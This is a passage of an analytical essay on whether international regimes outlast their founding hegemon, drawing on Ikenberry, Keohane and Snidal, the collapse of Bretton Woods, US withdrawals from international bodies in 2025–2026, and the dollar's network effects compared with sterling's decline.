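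Fear of the Soviet Union might be enough to explain the cohesion of the Western countries, even without institutions. Governments that expect a Soviet attack will put up with American leadership whether or not America restrains itself. Ikenberry concedes that the Cold War makes the effect of institutions hard to assess, because it also pushed these countries to cooperate. This objection applies less to the economic bodies and the UN than to NATO, because negotiators designed them in 1944 and 1945, while the Soviet Union was still an ally.

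He therefore relies on the years after 1989. If fear had held the Western countries together, they should have drifted apart once the threat was gone. Some scholars expected trade to split into regional blocs, and Germany and Japan to become strategic rivals of the United States again, but neither happened in the following decade. NATO survived without an obvious task and took in former members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance it had opposed.

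This is good evidence against the simplest version of the Cold War explanation, but poor evidence that institutions can outlast a founder's dominance, because the Soviet collapse left the United States more dominant than before. Ikenberry wrote that its lead over its nearest rival was larger than any leading state had enjoyed for three centuries. Hegemonic stability theory also predicts that institutions will survive in those conditions. So do the realist scholars he discusses, who think that other states did not try to balance American power because it was too great, or because the United States used its resources to reassure them. Testing whether institutions outlast dominance requires a case in which the hegemon declines while the common enemy remains.

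### Orders built to keep someone out

Lascurettes goes further in *Orders of Exclusion* (2020). He argues that dominant states usually make fundamental changes to international rules because they see a major new threat, and that they choose rules to weaken it. They restrict behaviour when the threat is military, for example by banning conquest, and restrict membership when it is also ideological. On his reading, the Concert protected conservative monarchies from revolution, Wilson's Covenant was largely a response to the Bolshevik Revolution in Russia, and the order after 1945 came to target the Soviet Union. The leading states changed little in 1848, 1856 and 1989, when they saw little threat.

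Several scholars debated the book with Lascurettes in Shifrinson, Ashford and colleagues (2021), *Roundtable XII-12*. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky thought 1919 fitted the theory especially badly, because Britain and France were probably more concerned with punishing Germany than with Bolshevism, and it was the United States that ended up outside the order. Lascurettes replied that this supports his theory, because Wilson and his Republican critics wanted different orders because they feared different things. Gunitsky also saw a problem with the method. Perceptions of threat are vague, so a change in the rules seems to confirm the theory, while a lack of change can be explained by saying that leaders saw no threat. To avoid this, a researcher would need evidence of what leaders feared other than the rules they later made.

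The settlement of 1815 gives the thesis partial support. The powers welcomed France back once it had a king again, so they were excluding revolutionary government rather than a rival state. Yet Britain, the richest of them, refused to help enforce the exclusion. The order after 1945 fits the thesis better in its later years than at its beginning. Ikenberry argued in the roundtable that Roosevelt's overwhelming aim was to prevent another Depression and another collapse of democracy. Lascurettes accepts that Roosevelt imagined an inclusive order, which his successors turned against the communist states. That sequence explains why the United Nations included the Soviet Union and NATO did not.

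By the end of their exchange, Ikenberry and Lascurettes agreed that every order includes some states and excludes others. They still disagree about whether a hegemon thinks first about relations among the members, as Ikenberry argues, or about outsiders, as Lascurettes does.

Lascurettes tries to explain why states build orders and leaves open how long they last. But if members joined mainly to keep a rival out, one would expect them to lose interest when the rival disappears. Most members did not lose interest after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so either their original motive was broader or they had since found other reasons to stay. If Ikenberry is right that the order's expansion after the Cold War weakened it, then exclusion had been helping to hold it together.

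### What three cases can prove

Ikenberry's two variables did increase over the three settlements, and so did the ambition of the institutions. Other things changed at the same time.

| | 1815 | 1919 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's advantage | Modest, with Russia a near equal | Large in wealth, brief in arms | Very large outside the Soviet sphere |
| Democracies among the main parties | None in the modern sense | United States, Britain, France | Most of the Western group |
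| Earlier attempt to learn from | No comparable one | The Concert | The Concert and the League |
| Common enemy | France, then revolution | Disputed | Soviet Union, within a few years |
| What they built | Regular meetings | A League that the leader did not join | A wide set of global and Western bodies |

With three cases and at least four possible causes, comparison cannot show which cause was responsible. The cases are also not independent. Charles Webster says in *The Congress of Vienna, 1814-1815* that he wrote it in eleven weeks of 1918, at the request of the Foreign Office's librarian, for a series of handbooks on subjects likely to arise in the peace negotiations. Lascurettes notes that Wilson meant the League to be the opposite of the Vienna system, and that Roosevelt used the Concert as a guide in designing the UN Security Council. Part of the growth in institutions may come from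 statesmen trying to correct the previous settlement.

The choice of cases matters too. Ikenberry wants to explain differences among settlements in which the leading states used binding institutions, so he leaves out those of 1648 and 1713, in which they did not. Roberts asks why he also leaves out the congresses of 1856 and 1878.

Three cases can still refute a sweeping claim, since that takes only one counterexample. The League shows that a wide lead in power and democratic partners are not enough to produce a bargain. The Concert shows that great powers can restrain themselves for decades without being democracies or having a permanent organisation.

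Only the settlement of 1945 offers a long test of how regimes fare when their founder declines. Britain was still rising for most of the Concert's life, and the United States was not declining when it rejected the League. Even the post-1945 test is uneven, because America's lead narrowed until the 1970s, widened after 1989 and has since narrowed again as China has grown. Since 2025 the United States has also been withdrawing from the settlement, so if an institution weakens now, either withdrawal or decline could be the cause. But the settlement had separate regimes for money, trade and defence, and America's advantage shrank at different times in each, so they can be compared with one another.

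## Why might rules survive the decline of the state that made them?

During the 1970s the American lead in trade and income narrowed, yet governments kept meeting at the IMF and bargaining under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that set the main rules of trade. *The Demand for International Regimes* (Keohane, 1982) criticised hegemonic stability theory for considering only supply, meaning whether some state is strong enough to provide rules, and ignoring demand, meaning what governments gain from having them. The theory therefore could not explain why regimes lag behind changes in power, or why some institutions last longer than others that deal with the same subject. Two years later, *After Hegemony* explained what the demand consists of. Keohane accepted his opponents' premise that governments are selfish and calculating, but argued that they would often keep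 a regime going anyway.

### What members gain from an existing regime

He started from an argument by the economist Ronald Coase. Soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a nearby laundry. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 to dry its washing indoors. Even if the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry can pay it between $10,000 and $20,000 to stop, and both come out ahead. Coase's bargain requires clear legal rights, full information and costless negotiation. World politics has none of these, so governments miss many deals that would benefit both sides. A regime is useful to governments because it partly makes up for the lack of these conditions.

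An established regime most obviously saves governments transaction costs, the expense of arranging and policing a deal. It gives them a meeting place, a secretariat and settled principles, so adding an issue takes less work than starting from nothing. Its rules also raise the transaction costs of some deals. Under GATT, for example, a country that discriminated against a trading partner gave that partner a justification for retaliating.

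Keohane thought information mattered even more. If buyers cannot tell a sound used car from a bad one, they offer a low price for both, and people with sound cars stop selling. Governments have a similar problem when they cannot tell which partners will keep their word. A regime gives them standards for judging one another's conduct, and its secretariat can supply the same figures to everyone. Officials who work together for years also learn things the secretariat does not publish, and sometimes see each other's confidential papers.

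Members may also keep rules that hurt them. Suppose a country's makers of nuts and bolts want import quotas. The quotas might suit the government if bolts were the only issue, but it also wants to sell semiconductors abroad, and an offended partner could keep that market closed. Such links between issues give a government reason to accept a loss on one of them. Formal punishment explained little of this compliance, since GATT's members had used its retaliation provisions only once, and ineffectively. Fear of setting a bad precedent is also a weak motive, because most of the damage falls on other countries. A bad reputation, however, harms the rule-breaker, which will get worse terms in later agreements.

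All this explains why governments want a regime, but they might still want a different one. To explain why they keep the one they have, Keohane used the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's account of sunk costs. Members have already spent years negotiating the existing rules. A rational government should ignore the time and effort it can't recover, but not the working arrangement they produced. Keeping that arrangement takes less work than building another, so a regime can last even when every member would prefer somewhat different rules. This lock-in is strongest where regimes are hardest to build.

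The economist Oliver Williamson had found a similar pattern in a 1965 model of a few large firms that share a market. The firms settle at either a high or a low level of cooperation. They need very good conditions to move from the low level to the high one, but they can then stay there in conditions too poor for them to have started, because they talk to each other and have a record of working together. Suppose conditions are rated from 0 to 10, and cooperation starts only at 7 or above and ends only below 3. At 5, firms would continue cooperating if they already were, but would not start. A hegemon might push conditions up to 7 for a few years after a war. When it declines and conditions fall back to 5, the regime it founded can continue.

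The trade record of the 1970s and early 1980s gave this some support. Governments protected textiles, steel and other struggling industries, but industrial countries' exports grew faster than output in every year except the recessions of 1975 and 1982–83, when they fell. The United States mostly asked exporting countries to limit their own sales, through "voluntary export restraints", instead of imposing quotas. Quotas would have needed no foreign negotiation and would have kept more of the profit at home, but they would have conflicted directly with GATT's rules. Washington was evading those rules, but it gave up these advantages to avoid breaking them openly, which is hard to explain if the rules had no influence. The restraints also often had loopholes that let imports keep growing.

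### Can a small group replace the hegemon?

Even if every member wants to keep a regime, somebody has to maintain it. In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, Snidal (1985) pointed out that the benevolent and coercive versions of the theory both assume that the other states cannot organise themselves, but argued that a small group of them sometimes can, in which case the hegemon's decline need not end cooperation.

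Suppose a regime yields 50 units of benefit a year, which countries receive in proportion to the size of their economies. It costs 12 a year to run, plus another 10 while its members are building it.

| Who pays | Their benefit | While building (cost 22) | Once built (cost 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state with half the economy | 25 | Gains 3 | Gains 13 |
| Two states with a fifth each | 20 | Lose 2 | Gain 8 |
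| One state with a fifth | 10 | Loses 12 | Loses 2 |

A state with half the world economy can found a regime alone. Suppose its share then falls to a fifth, a second state also has a fifth, and the rest belongs to many small countries. Neither large state would run the regime by itself, but together they would gain 8 a year from running it, even if the small countries receive benefits of 30 and pay nothing.

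The table treats each year separately, which exaggerates the difficulty of founding a regime. If construction takes one year, the two states lose 2 once and gain 8 in every later year, so two patient states that trusted each other would build it. They might hold back because neither knows whether the other will still contribute next year, and without a regime they have few ways to find out. An existing regime is easier to maintain partly because its members have already seen each other contribute.

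The two states must also agree on how to split the cost. The regime costs 12 to keep, and each state would pay up to 10, so either could pay 10 and the other 2, or they could settle on any split in between. Each has a reason to hold out for the smaller share, and the regime could lapse while they argue.

With exactly two payers, neither can free-ride on the other, because the regime ends if either stops paying. Adding a third state with a fifth of the economy would make the group richer but less dependable, because any two could then cover the cost and each might leave it to the others. A single state with three-tenths of the economy raises a similar problem. It receives 15 and would pay the full cost of 12 itself if it had to, so everyone else can safely refuse to pay. Members can limit free-riding if they can exclude countries that don't pay, as when they cut tariffs only for one another.

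Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed with Snidal that cooperation can survive a hegemon's decline but thought his argument for this was ill-founded, and offered another model. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, argued that critics of hegemonic stability theory had overstated their case, because even among a few states, each one's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do, and that can prevent cooperation. According to *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, a small group of powerful countries needs an institution to act together, because distrust and the temptation to break agreements persist in small groups. A group that inherits a working organisation already has the institution it needs.

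### Had the United States declined?

Susan Strange rejected the debate's premise that American dominance had declined. In *The Persistent Myth of Lost Hegemony* (1987), she argued that the United States had lost little of its "structural power", its ability to shape the setting in which other states and companies have to operate, and that it still led in security, production, finance and knowledge. She attributed the economic disorder of the period largely to American decisions, which the country was strong enough to impose on others. Other critics distinguished a state's share of resources from its control over outcomes, and thought American control had barely weakened.

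If they were right, the post-war regimes had not yet lost their hegemon by 1984, and Keohane's later dating supports their case. He had argued in January 1984 that the United States had already lost the ability to make and enforce the rules of the world economy, as he recalled in Keohane (2016), *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*. But in a Harvard lecture in December 2016, published as Keohane (2016), *International Institutions In an Era of Populism, Nationalism, and Diffusion of Power*, he defined hegemony in almost the same words and said that its end was only then coming into view. He added that American hegemony had been a background condition of his work on institutions with the political scientist Joseph Nye. By that account, the United States was still the hegemon when he wrote his theory of cooperation after hegemony.

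Keohane expected a long lag between American decline and the disruption of regimes, because the post-war regimes had unusually dense networks of officials. Gilpin's theory also allows for a lag, so both theories can predict that the rules will survive for several decades. The order in which regimes weakened is therefore more informative than whether they survived that long.

*After Hegemony* compared the international regimes for trade, money and oil and found that they declined unevenly. Oil fitted hegemonic stability theory best. The United States had used up its spare production capacity by the early 1970s and could no longer cover a shortage, and the order it had upheld with the large oil companies broke down in 1973. In trade, pressure from domestic industries explained the new protection at least as well as the loss of American power did. In money, the United States itself broke the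 central rules in 1971, which looks as much like defection by the founder as a result of its decline. The organisations at the centre of the trade and monetary regimes survived these changes.

After the oil crisis of 1973–74, oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency and agreed on a formula for sharing supplies in an emergency. Keohane concluded that a sudden, severe crisis can prompt states to create a regime without a hegemon. But the agency did little to stop its members bidding against one another for oil in 1979, and it was only somewhat more effective in 1980.

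### When the founder no longer wants the rules

The events of 2025 and 2026 are closer to a founder's defection than to its decline. In February 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to stop participating in the UN Human Rights Council and to stop funding it, as UNN reports in *The United States explained its withdrawal from the UN Human Rights Council* (2026). The same order began a review of every international organisation and treaty to which the country belonged. On 7 January 2026 he signed a memorandum, printed in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), directing his government to leave 66 bodies, 35 outside the UN and 31 within it. The White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) that these bodies no longer served American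 interests.

Four bodies outside the 66 bring the count to at least 70, not including the Paris climate agreement. The Chinese outlet 环球网, in *“美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (2026), lists three of them among the exits that Washington had announced earlier: the Human Rights Council, the World Health Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. The fourth is the Group of States against Corruption, a European monitoring body. The United States gave notice in September 2026 that it would leave, and only Russia and Belarus had left before, according to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift* (2026).

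That number is a poor measure of how much has changed. Some entries on the UN list, such as the Department of Economic and Social Affairs, are offices that never had member states. For UN bodies, the Federal Register text defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits. Many of the others are small and technical, like the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. A few matter a great deal, including the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the parent treaty of the Paris agreement. The list does not include the IMF, the World Bank, the World Trade Organization (WTO) or NATO.

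Several of the mechanisms in *After Hegemony* are weak against a founder of this kind. A reputation for keeping agreements is much less valuable to a government that wants fewer of them. Partners can retaliate on other issues, but the founder can hit back. In *The End of the Long American Century*, Keohane and Nye (2025) explain that a country that buys much more from a partner than it sells can do more harm by closing its market than the partner can do in return. China sells the United States about three times as much as it buys from it, and the European Union sells it 1.6 times as much as it buys. Keohane and Nye thought Trump was right about this leverage but was using it badly, because partners who feel bullied reduce their dependence when they can, which shrinks American power.

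A regime can also lose information when a founder stays away. The Human Rights Council reviews all 193 UN members every four or five years. In November 2026 the United States was about to become the first country to stay away from its review entirely, according to Keaten (2026), in *The US to become first nation to fully shun a UN Human Rights Council review*. The Council had already postponed the session by a year, hoping Washington would reconsider, and its procedure requires the country to be present for a review. Critics fear that other governments will copy the United States. Until now, even governments that resent the scrutiny have taken part. If they continue to do so, the reviews will have proved less dependent on American support than critics fear.

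Suppose, in the earlier example, that the founder keeps half the world economy but stops paying. The other countries still receive a benefit of 25 and could cover the cost of 12. But part of this benefit probably comes from dealing with the founder, for instance through its market. If the founder's departure halves their benefit, they have 12.5 to cover a cost of 12, and almost any disagreement over shares would end the regime. A regime is safer if most of its benefits come from dealings among the remaining members.

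Trade may be such a regime. Kahler (2026), in *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*, reports that other countries have not followed the United States into protectionism, as they did in the 1930s, but have sped up trade agreements with one another. He adds that the American share of world trade is smaller than many Americans believe, and that most of the disruption has been in trade between the United States and China. The other countries' response is better evidence for Keohane's argument than anything from the 1970s, although the tariffs date only from 2025. However, it is stronger evidence that trade has stayed open than that the global rules have survived. Kahler also finds that the major powers have undermined the WTO by stretching the definition of national security to justify trade restrictions. He expects any new order to come from middle powers, regional bodies and networks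 of officials, companies and campaigners.

Keohane had become less certain by 2016, when he said in a lecture that it was unresolved whether institutions could still reduce uncertainty and transaction costs in a fragmented world without strong American leadership. He expected overlapping bodies with competing rules, and thought institutions might increasingly resemble the Concert of Europe, where governments adjusted to one another but seldom made joint decisions.

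Ikenberry was more hopeful about the organisations than about the order as a whole. In February 2026 he told Maben (2026), in *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, that the order had become more likely to collapse because the Trump administration was deliberately trying to undermine it. But he called the institutions "very hard to kill", and expected the World Health Organization and the trade bodies to continue with less money or more Chinese influence until a future American government rejoined them. Canada, Japan, South Korea and others have their own reasons to keep them working, and China wants open trade because its growth depends on exports. This is mostly an argument that the organisations will survive, and they could do so even if they were hollowed out. Ikenberry also doubted that partners would fully trust a returning United States,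 since they now know that voters can elect such a president twice. He thought Congress would have to limit what presidents can do by executive order.

Cottiero, Hafner-Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?*, expect overlapping regional orders to grow around weakened universal institutions, and the change to become harder to reverse the longer it lasts. Williamson's model suggests one reason. A founder that changes its mind can rejoin a working regime if the other members have kept cooperating at 5 on the scale. But if conditions fall to 2 and cooperation stops, a recovery to 5 will not restart it. Conditions would have to return to 7, and the members would trust the founder less than they did the first time.

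## What survived of Bretton Woods after 1971?

In August 1971 the United States broke the central rule of the monetary regime it had founded, although it still had the world's largest economy. By March 1973 the regime's fixed exchange rates had also ended. Yet the two organisations founded with it, the IMF and the World Bank, are still lending. Whether Bretton Woods counts as a lasting regime depends on which part we look at and why that part ended or survived.

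### The 1944 agreement

Delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944. They wanted stable exchange rates without the rigidity of the old gold standard, which forced countries losing gold to let their prices and wages fall. *U.S. Policy in the Bretton Woods Era* (Meltzer, 1991) describes the rules. Each member set a parity for its currency and kept the market rate within 1 percent of it. The United States promised to buy and sell gold at $35 an ounce. The IMF could lend to a member with a temporary payments deficit. A member in "fundamental disequilibrium", which the agreement did not define, could change its parity. Governments could also restrict capital flows, which let them set interest rates to suit their own economies without investors moving money abroad.

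John Maynard Keynes of the British Treasury and Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury had drawn up rival plans and disagreed about who must adjust when payments are out of balance. A country that keeps paying out more than it earns eventually runs out of reserves and has to cut its spending or devalue. A country in surplus is under no such pressure, although it could restore the balance just as well by spending more or letting its currency rise. Keynes proposed a clearing union where countries would settle their accounts in a new currency, bancor, and would be charged for large surpluses as well as large deficits. Deficit countries could have run up overdrafts of about $26 billion, largely to buy American goods. Under White's plan, the United States risked no more than its own subscription of $2.75 billion.

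White made one concession, the scarce-currency clause. If the IMF was running out of dollars because members needed so many, it could declare the dollar scarce, and members could then restrict their purchases from the United States. The IMF never used the clause, even in the late 1940s, when Europe was very short of dollars. American aid under the Marshall Plan covered much of that shortage.

The Bretton Woods conference adopted what amounted to White's plan, according to *The Messy Legacy of Harry Dexter White* (Boughton 2024). *Why White, Not Keynes* (Boughton 2002) attributes this partly to America's economic superiority and partly to White's ideas, which Boughton considered more multilateral than Keynes's and stricter about monetary discipline. *Overshadowed Founder* (Ghosh 2022) notes that a system based on the dollar also seemed more practical than one based on a new currency because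 Congress had to ratify the agreement.

The United States accepted two limits in return for a system built around its own currency. It would lose gold if it sent more dollars abroad than other countries wanted to hold, and it could not easily change its exchange rate because the other members set their parities against the dollar. The British feared another American slump and obtained safeguards against one, but Meltzer writes that the negotiators hardly considered American inflation and wrote no rules to stop it from spreading.

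### The run on American gold

The system began to work fully only at the end of 1958, when the main European currencies became convertible for trade. The United States had started with about three-quarters of the world's monetary gold, and had welcomed it as a sign of recovery when some of that gold flowed to Europe. At the end of 1959 it still held $19.5 billion worth, almost half the world total. For most of the 1960s it ran a payments deficit even though it earned more from trade than it spent, because the surplus did not cover its investment, military spending and aid abroad. It paid the difference in gold and dollars, and foreign central banks kept many of the dollars as reserves.

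The economist Robert Triffin warned Congress in 1959 that the Bretton Woods system could not last. World trade was growing faster than the supply of gold, so other countries needed more and more dollars as reserves. If the United States ended its deficits, the world would run short of reserves. If it continued them, foreign claims would eventually exceed its gold, and central banks would rush to convert their dollars while they still could. The United States would then have to raise interest rates sharply. Triffin expected a depression either way, and the problem became known as Triffin's dilemma.

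*Triffin* (Bordo and McCauley, 2017) reports that total foreign claims passed the value of American gold in 1958. The claims of foreign governments and central banks mattered more, because private holders could not count on getting gold for their dollars. Those official claims passed the gold stock in 1964, or in 1962 if we include dollars that central banks kept outside the United States. The gold stock fell from $15.5 billion in 1964 to $10.2 billion in 1971, according to *Historical Statistics of the United States Millennial Edition Online* (Cambridge University Press).

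Suppose a country promises to exchange its currency for gold but has enough gold for only a third of the claims on it. The first central banks to ask will get all their gold, and the last will get none. Each has a reason to ask early, but the country can keep its promise as long as most of them wait. The economist Barry Eichengreen compares the United States to a bank, and other central banks' support for the dollar, which ran out in 1971, to deposit insurance.

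Governments spent the 1960s trying to prevent a run. In October 1960 the price of gold in London jumped to $40. Ghizoni's *Nixon Ends Convertibility of U.S. Dollars to Gold and Announces Wage/Price Controls* recounts that eight central banks set up the London Gold Pool a year later and used their combined reserves to hold the price at $35. The pool worked for six years. Then France pulled out, Britain's devaluation of the pound set off a new rush for gold, and the pool collapsed in March 1968. The seven remaining members stopped selling gold on the private market and used it only to settle debts between governments.

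American inflation made all this harder. It rose from under 2 percent a year at the start of 1965 to 6 percent at the end of the decade, according to Humpage's *The Smithsonian Agreement*. The government was paying for the Vietnam War and new social programmes at the same time. Meltzer found little evidence that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, ever tried to set its policy to suit fixed exchange rates, or that any administration objected when it didn't.

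### From the gold window to floating rates

In June 1969 a group of officials led by Paul Volcker of the Treasury gave President Nixon three options: raise the dollar price of gold, suspend convertibility at once, or negotiate changes with other countries. They recommended negotiation, with suspension as a fallback. They did not offer the option of slowing the economy or spending less on foreign policy. *The President, Policy Implementation, and the Short Road to Camp David*, a chapter of *Closing the Gold Window*, attributes the omission to a consensus among officials that national autonomy came before the regime. Nixon shared their view. At a meeting in November 1970 he reportedly lost his temper when the balance of payments came up, and complained that nobody worried about unemployment.

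By the summer of 1971 central banks were rapidly converting dollars into gold. Nixon met fifteen advisers at Camp David and announced on 15 August that he was closing the "gold window", so that foreign governments could no longer exchange dollars for gold. He called the suspension temporary (Fortune 2016). He also froze wages and prices for 90 days and imposed a 10 percent surcharge on imports, which he could trade for changes in other countries' exchange rates. By September, according to the State Department's *Volume Summary*, Washington wanted to improve its balance on goods and services by at least $13 billion.

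In December 1971 the leading industrial countries met at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington and agreed on new parities, which lowered the dollar by about 10.7 percent on average against the other main currencies. The official price of gold rose to $38 an ounce, but the United States did not resume selling it. Through 1972 other central banks defended the new rates by buying dollars they did not want, which added to inflation in their countries. The United States devalued the dollar again in February 1973, raising the official gold price to $42, and within a month nearly all the major currencies were floating, with their values set mainly by the market.

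IMF members later changed the law to match practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Brief History of the Gold Standard in the United States* (2011) dates the end of the dollar's last official links to gold to 1976. Amended IMF Articles, which took effect in 1978, let a member float its currency or peg it to almost anything except gold. Members must not manipulate their exchange rates to gain an unfair advantage, and the IMF regularly reviews their policies, which is known as surveillance.

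### What ended and what adapted

| Part of the 1944 agreement | What happened to it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar convertible into gold | The United States suspended it in 1971 and never restored it | Ended |
| Fixed but adjustable exchange rates | The main currencies floated in 1973, and members made this legal in 1978 | Ended |
| Right to control capital flows | It is still in the Articles, though most rich countries stopped using it | Kept |
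| IMF oversight of exchange rates | Surveillance of policies replaced approval of parities | Adapted |
| IMF lending | It shifted from defending parities to managing wider crises | Adapted |
| World Bank lending | It shifted from reconstruction to development | Adapted |

The IMF soon took on new work. After oil prices rose in 1973–74, it borrowed from oil exporters and other countries with money to spare, and lent to importers that could not pay their bills. In 1982 Mexico ran out of money to service its foreign debt. The IMF's managing director, Jacques de Larosière, would not recommend a loan until the banks that had lent to Mexico promised about $5 billion more of their own money. Otherwise each bank could have used the IMF's money to get its own loans repaid. The IMF then managed similar crises across Latin America, lending on condition that governments changed their policies. It already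 had this tool. *American in the Shadows* (2006) credits White with the idea of attaching policy conditions to IMF credits.

The World Bank had changed its work long before 1971. It lent to France and other European countries for reconstruction in 1947, but the Marshall Plan soon dwarfed those loans, and the Bank turned to poorer countries. Its survival after 1971 is weak evidence that organisations can outlast their rules, because its lending had never depended on fixed exchange rates.

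### Persistence or defection?

The IMF is better evidence. It lost the exchange-rate rules it was founded to administer, and members still found it easier to give it new tasks than to build something else, as Keohane's theory would predict. But the founder, the United States, wanted it to survive. American banks had lent heavily to Latin America, so the United States had a strong interest in the IMF's handling of the debt crisis. American support made it easier for the IMF to survive.

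The collapse of the exchange-rate rules may show that rules fail once they become a burden to their founder, but that depends on whether the United States could have kept its promise to convert dollars into gold. Bordo and McCauley think it could have. They calculate that America's gold position after the war was no worse than Britain's in 1900, and it took the First World War to break sterling's link to gold. They argue that the system could have continued if the United States had kept prices stable. Triffin had predicted the run on gold, but he expected worldwide deflation rather than the inflation that occurred. Bordo (2018), in *The Imbalances of the Bretton Woods System 1965 to 1973*, identifies rising American inflation as the underlying cause of the collapse.

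On this evidence, the 1971 break was mainly a defection by the founder, the United States. Its relative decline contributed by making its promise to exchange dollars for gold harder to keep, since European and Japanese exporters had become stronger competitors and the world needed fewer dollars to buy American goods. Other members share the blame. *The operation and demise of the Bretton Woods system* (Bordo, 2017) attributes the collapse both to flaws in the design and to key members' unwillingness to follow the rules. Countries in surplus were reluctant to let their currencies rise, and nothing in the agreement forced them to.

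In 1944 the United States expected to be the main surplus country, and it did not want the pressure on surplus countries that Keynes had proposed. By the 1960s it had a payments deficit and could have used that pressure. Its import surcharge of 1971 was rather like a scarce-currency clause invoked on its own authority. A founder that expects to decline should therefore consider how its rules will treat it once it is weaker.

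Other members' conduct is some evidence that the rules did not depend entirely on the United States. For over a year after the Smithsonian meeting, they defended fixed rates at a real cost to themselves, although the United States had already broken its side of the agreement. After 1973, several Western European governments continued to fix their exchange rates against one another, and many of them later adopted the euro. They could maintain fixed rates among themselves, but no other country could take over America's promise to exchange dollars for gold.

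### American demands in 2025 and 2026

The IMF and the World Bank were not among the 66 bodies that the Trump administration decided to leave in January 2026. In a speech in April 2025, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had accused the IMF of spending too much time on climate change, gender and social issues, according to Axios' *Bessent demands fixes at IMF and World Bank* (2025). But he promised to support both institutions' core missions, and said that "America first does not mean America alone", as Fortune reported. The speech eased fears of an American withdrawal, according to the Center for Global Development's *For the Bretton Woods Institutions, “Staying True” Cannot Mean Standing Still*.

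Both institutions have since moved some way towards his demands. The Dallas Express reported that by October 2025 the IMF was merging its climate and gender units into one with a broader economic brief, and the World Bank had lifted its ban on financing nuclear power. In *Statement by Mr. Bessent* (April 2026), Bessent called on the Bank to drop its target of devoting 45 percent of its finance to climate, and welcomed plans at both institutions to stop their budgets growing faster than inflation. By October 2026 the Bank had removed its climate finance targets and planned to phase out lending to China and Poland, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). Bessent still wanted the Bank to finance oil and gas extraction, and the IMF to give up a hotel and a recreation centre.

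The Bretton Woods Project (2026), a critic of the IMF and the World Bank, argues that the United States is using its position as the largest shareholder to turn them into instruments of its foreign policy. That may overstate American control, since others might also have supported some of these changes. Still, the United States has probably gained more by staying and making demands than it could have by leaving.

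The IMF and the World Bank both still do substantial work. At their annual meetings in Bangkok in October 2026, the IMF advised governments on debt and inflation. The World Bank reported that it had more than tripled the private capital it raised for development that year, according to Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026). The Bank's president, Ajay Banga, wants it to concentrate on jobs because 1.2 billion young people will reach working age over the next decade, while only 420 million new jobs are currently projected.

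The surviving institutions show signs of strain, however. In April 2026 the committee of ministers that guides the IMF failed for the eighth time to agree on a joint statement, a failure the Bretton Woods Project attributes to rivalry among the major shareholders. The US administration has asked Congress for about 20 percent less new money for the Treasury's international programmes, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *The President’s FY27 Budget Request and the International Financial Institutions*. The administration says it remains committed to the IMF and is seeking congressional approval for the latest increase in quotas, which are members' subscriptions to the fund.

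Bessent's main remaining complaint about the IMF concerns trade imbalances. IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'* (2026) reports that he wants it to do more about countries whose policies hold down domestic spending or distort exchange rates, and that he warned it must speak up "or risk being sidelined". Keynes wanted something similar in 1944. The IMF can criticise such countries in its reviews, but it has real leverage only over borrowers, and countries with large surpluses seldom need to borrow.

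## Why did the dollar keep its role when sterling lost its own?

After the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971, central banks, exporters and borrowers around the world kept using dollars, although no treaty required them to. Sterling had once held a similar position and lost it, even though Britain spent decades trying to slow the loss. Comparing the two currencies shows how long lock-in lasts when it depends mainly on convenience rather than rules.

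### Why people use the currency that others use

A company that wants to change Chilean pesos into Thai baht may struggle to find anyone making the opposite trade. It is usually cheaper to change pesos into dollars and then dollars into baht, because both markets are busy. The European Central Bank (ECB) reports in *The international role of the euro, June 2026* (2026) that the dollar is on one side of almost 90 percent of foreign-exchange trades.

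This liquidity encourages other uses of the dollar. An exporter whose competitors quote prices in dollars usually does the same, so that a swing in exchange rates does not make its goods more expensive than theirs. A firm that earns dollars can borrow them without much exchange-rate risk, and it will find many lenders. About 60 percent of foreign-currency bonds and loans issued in 2025 were in dollars. Central banks hold dollars in reserve because their countries' importers and banks will need them in a crisis.

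A currency becomes more useful as more people use it, which economists call a network effect. Suppose a user's benefit from a currency is 10 times the share of other users who have it, plus whatever the currency offers by itself, such as low inflation. An incumbent with 80 percent of users gives a network benefit of 8, and a challenger with 20 percent gives 2. A user acting alone will switch only if the challenger's other benefits are greater than the incumbent's by more than 6. Everyone faces the same calculation, so they may all stay with a currency they agree is worse.

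Each user who switches makes switching easier for the next. The advantage the challenger needs falls to 4 when it has 30 percent of users, 2 at 40 percent and zero at 50 percent. A challenger with an advantage of 3 therefore gains no more users while its share is below 35 percent, but can take the whole market once its share is above that.

Coordination lowers the threshold. If users with 30 percent of the market moved together, the challenger would have half the market and give a network benefit of 5, so an advantage of just over 3 would be enough. If all users could choose together, either currency would give them a network benefit of 10, so they would pick the better one.

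Weaker network effects also help the challenger. If the benefit is only twice the share, a lone user needs an advantage of just over 1.2. The benefit may also level off once a market is large enough. If a fifth of users make a market busy enough to handle large trades cheaply, further growth adds little, and two currencies can coexist indefinitely.

### When did the dollar overtake sterling?

In the older account, sterling kept its lead long after Britain lost its economic lead, then fell suddenly, as would be expected if network effects were strong. The American economy had overtaken Britain's well before 1914, but Triffin estimated that sterling still made up about 80 percent of the world's foreign-exchange reserves in 1928 and about 70 percent in 1938. Later economists built on his figures and concluded that the dollar took the lead only after the Second World War.

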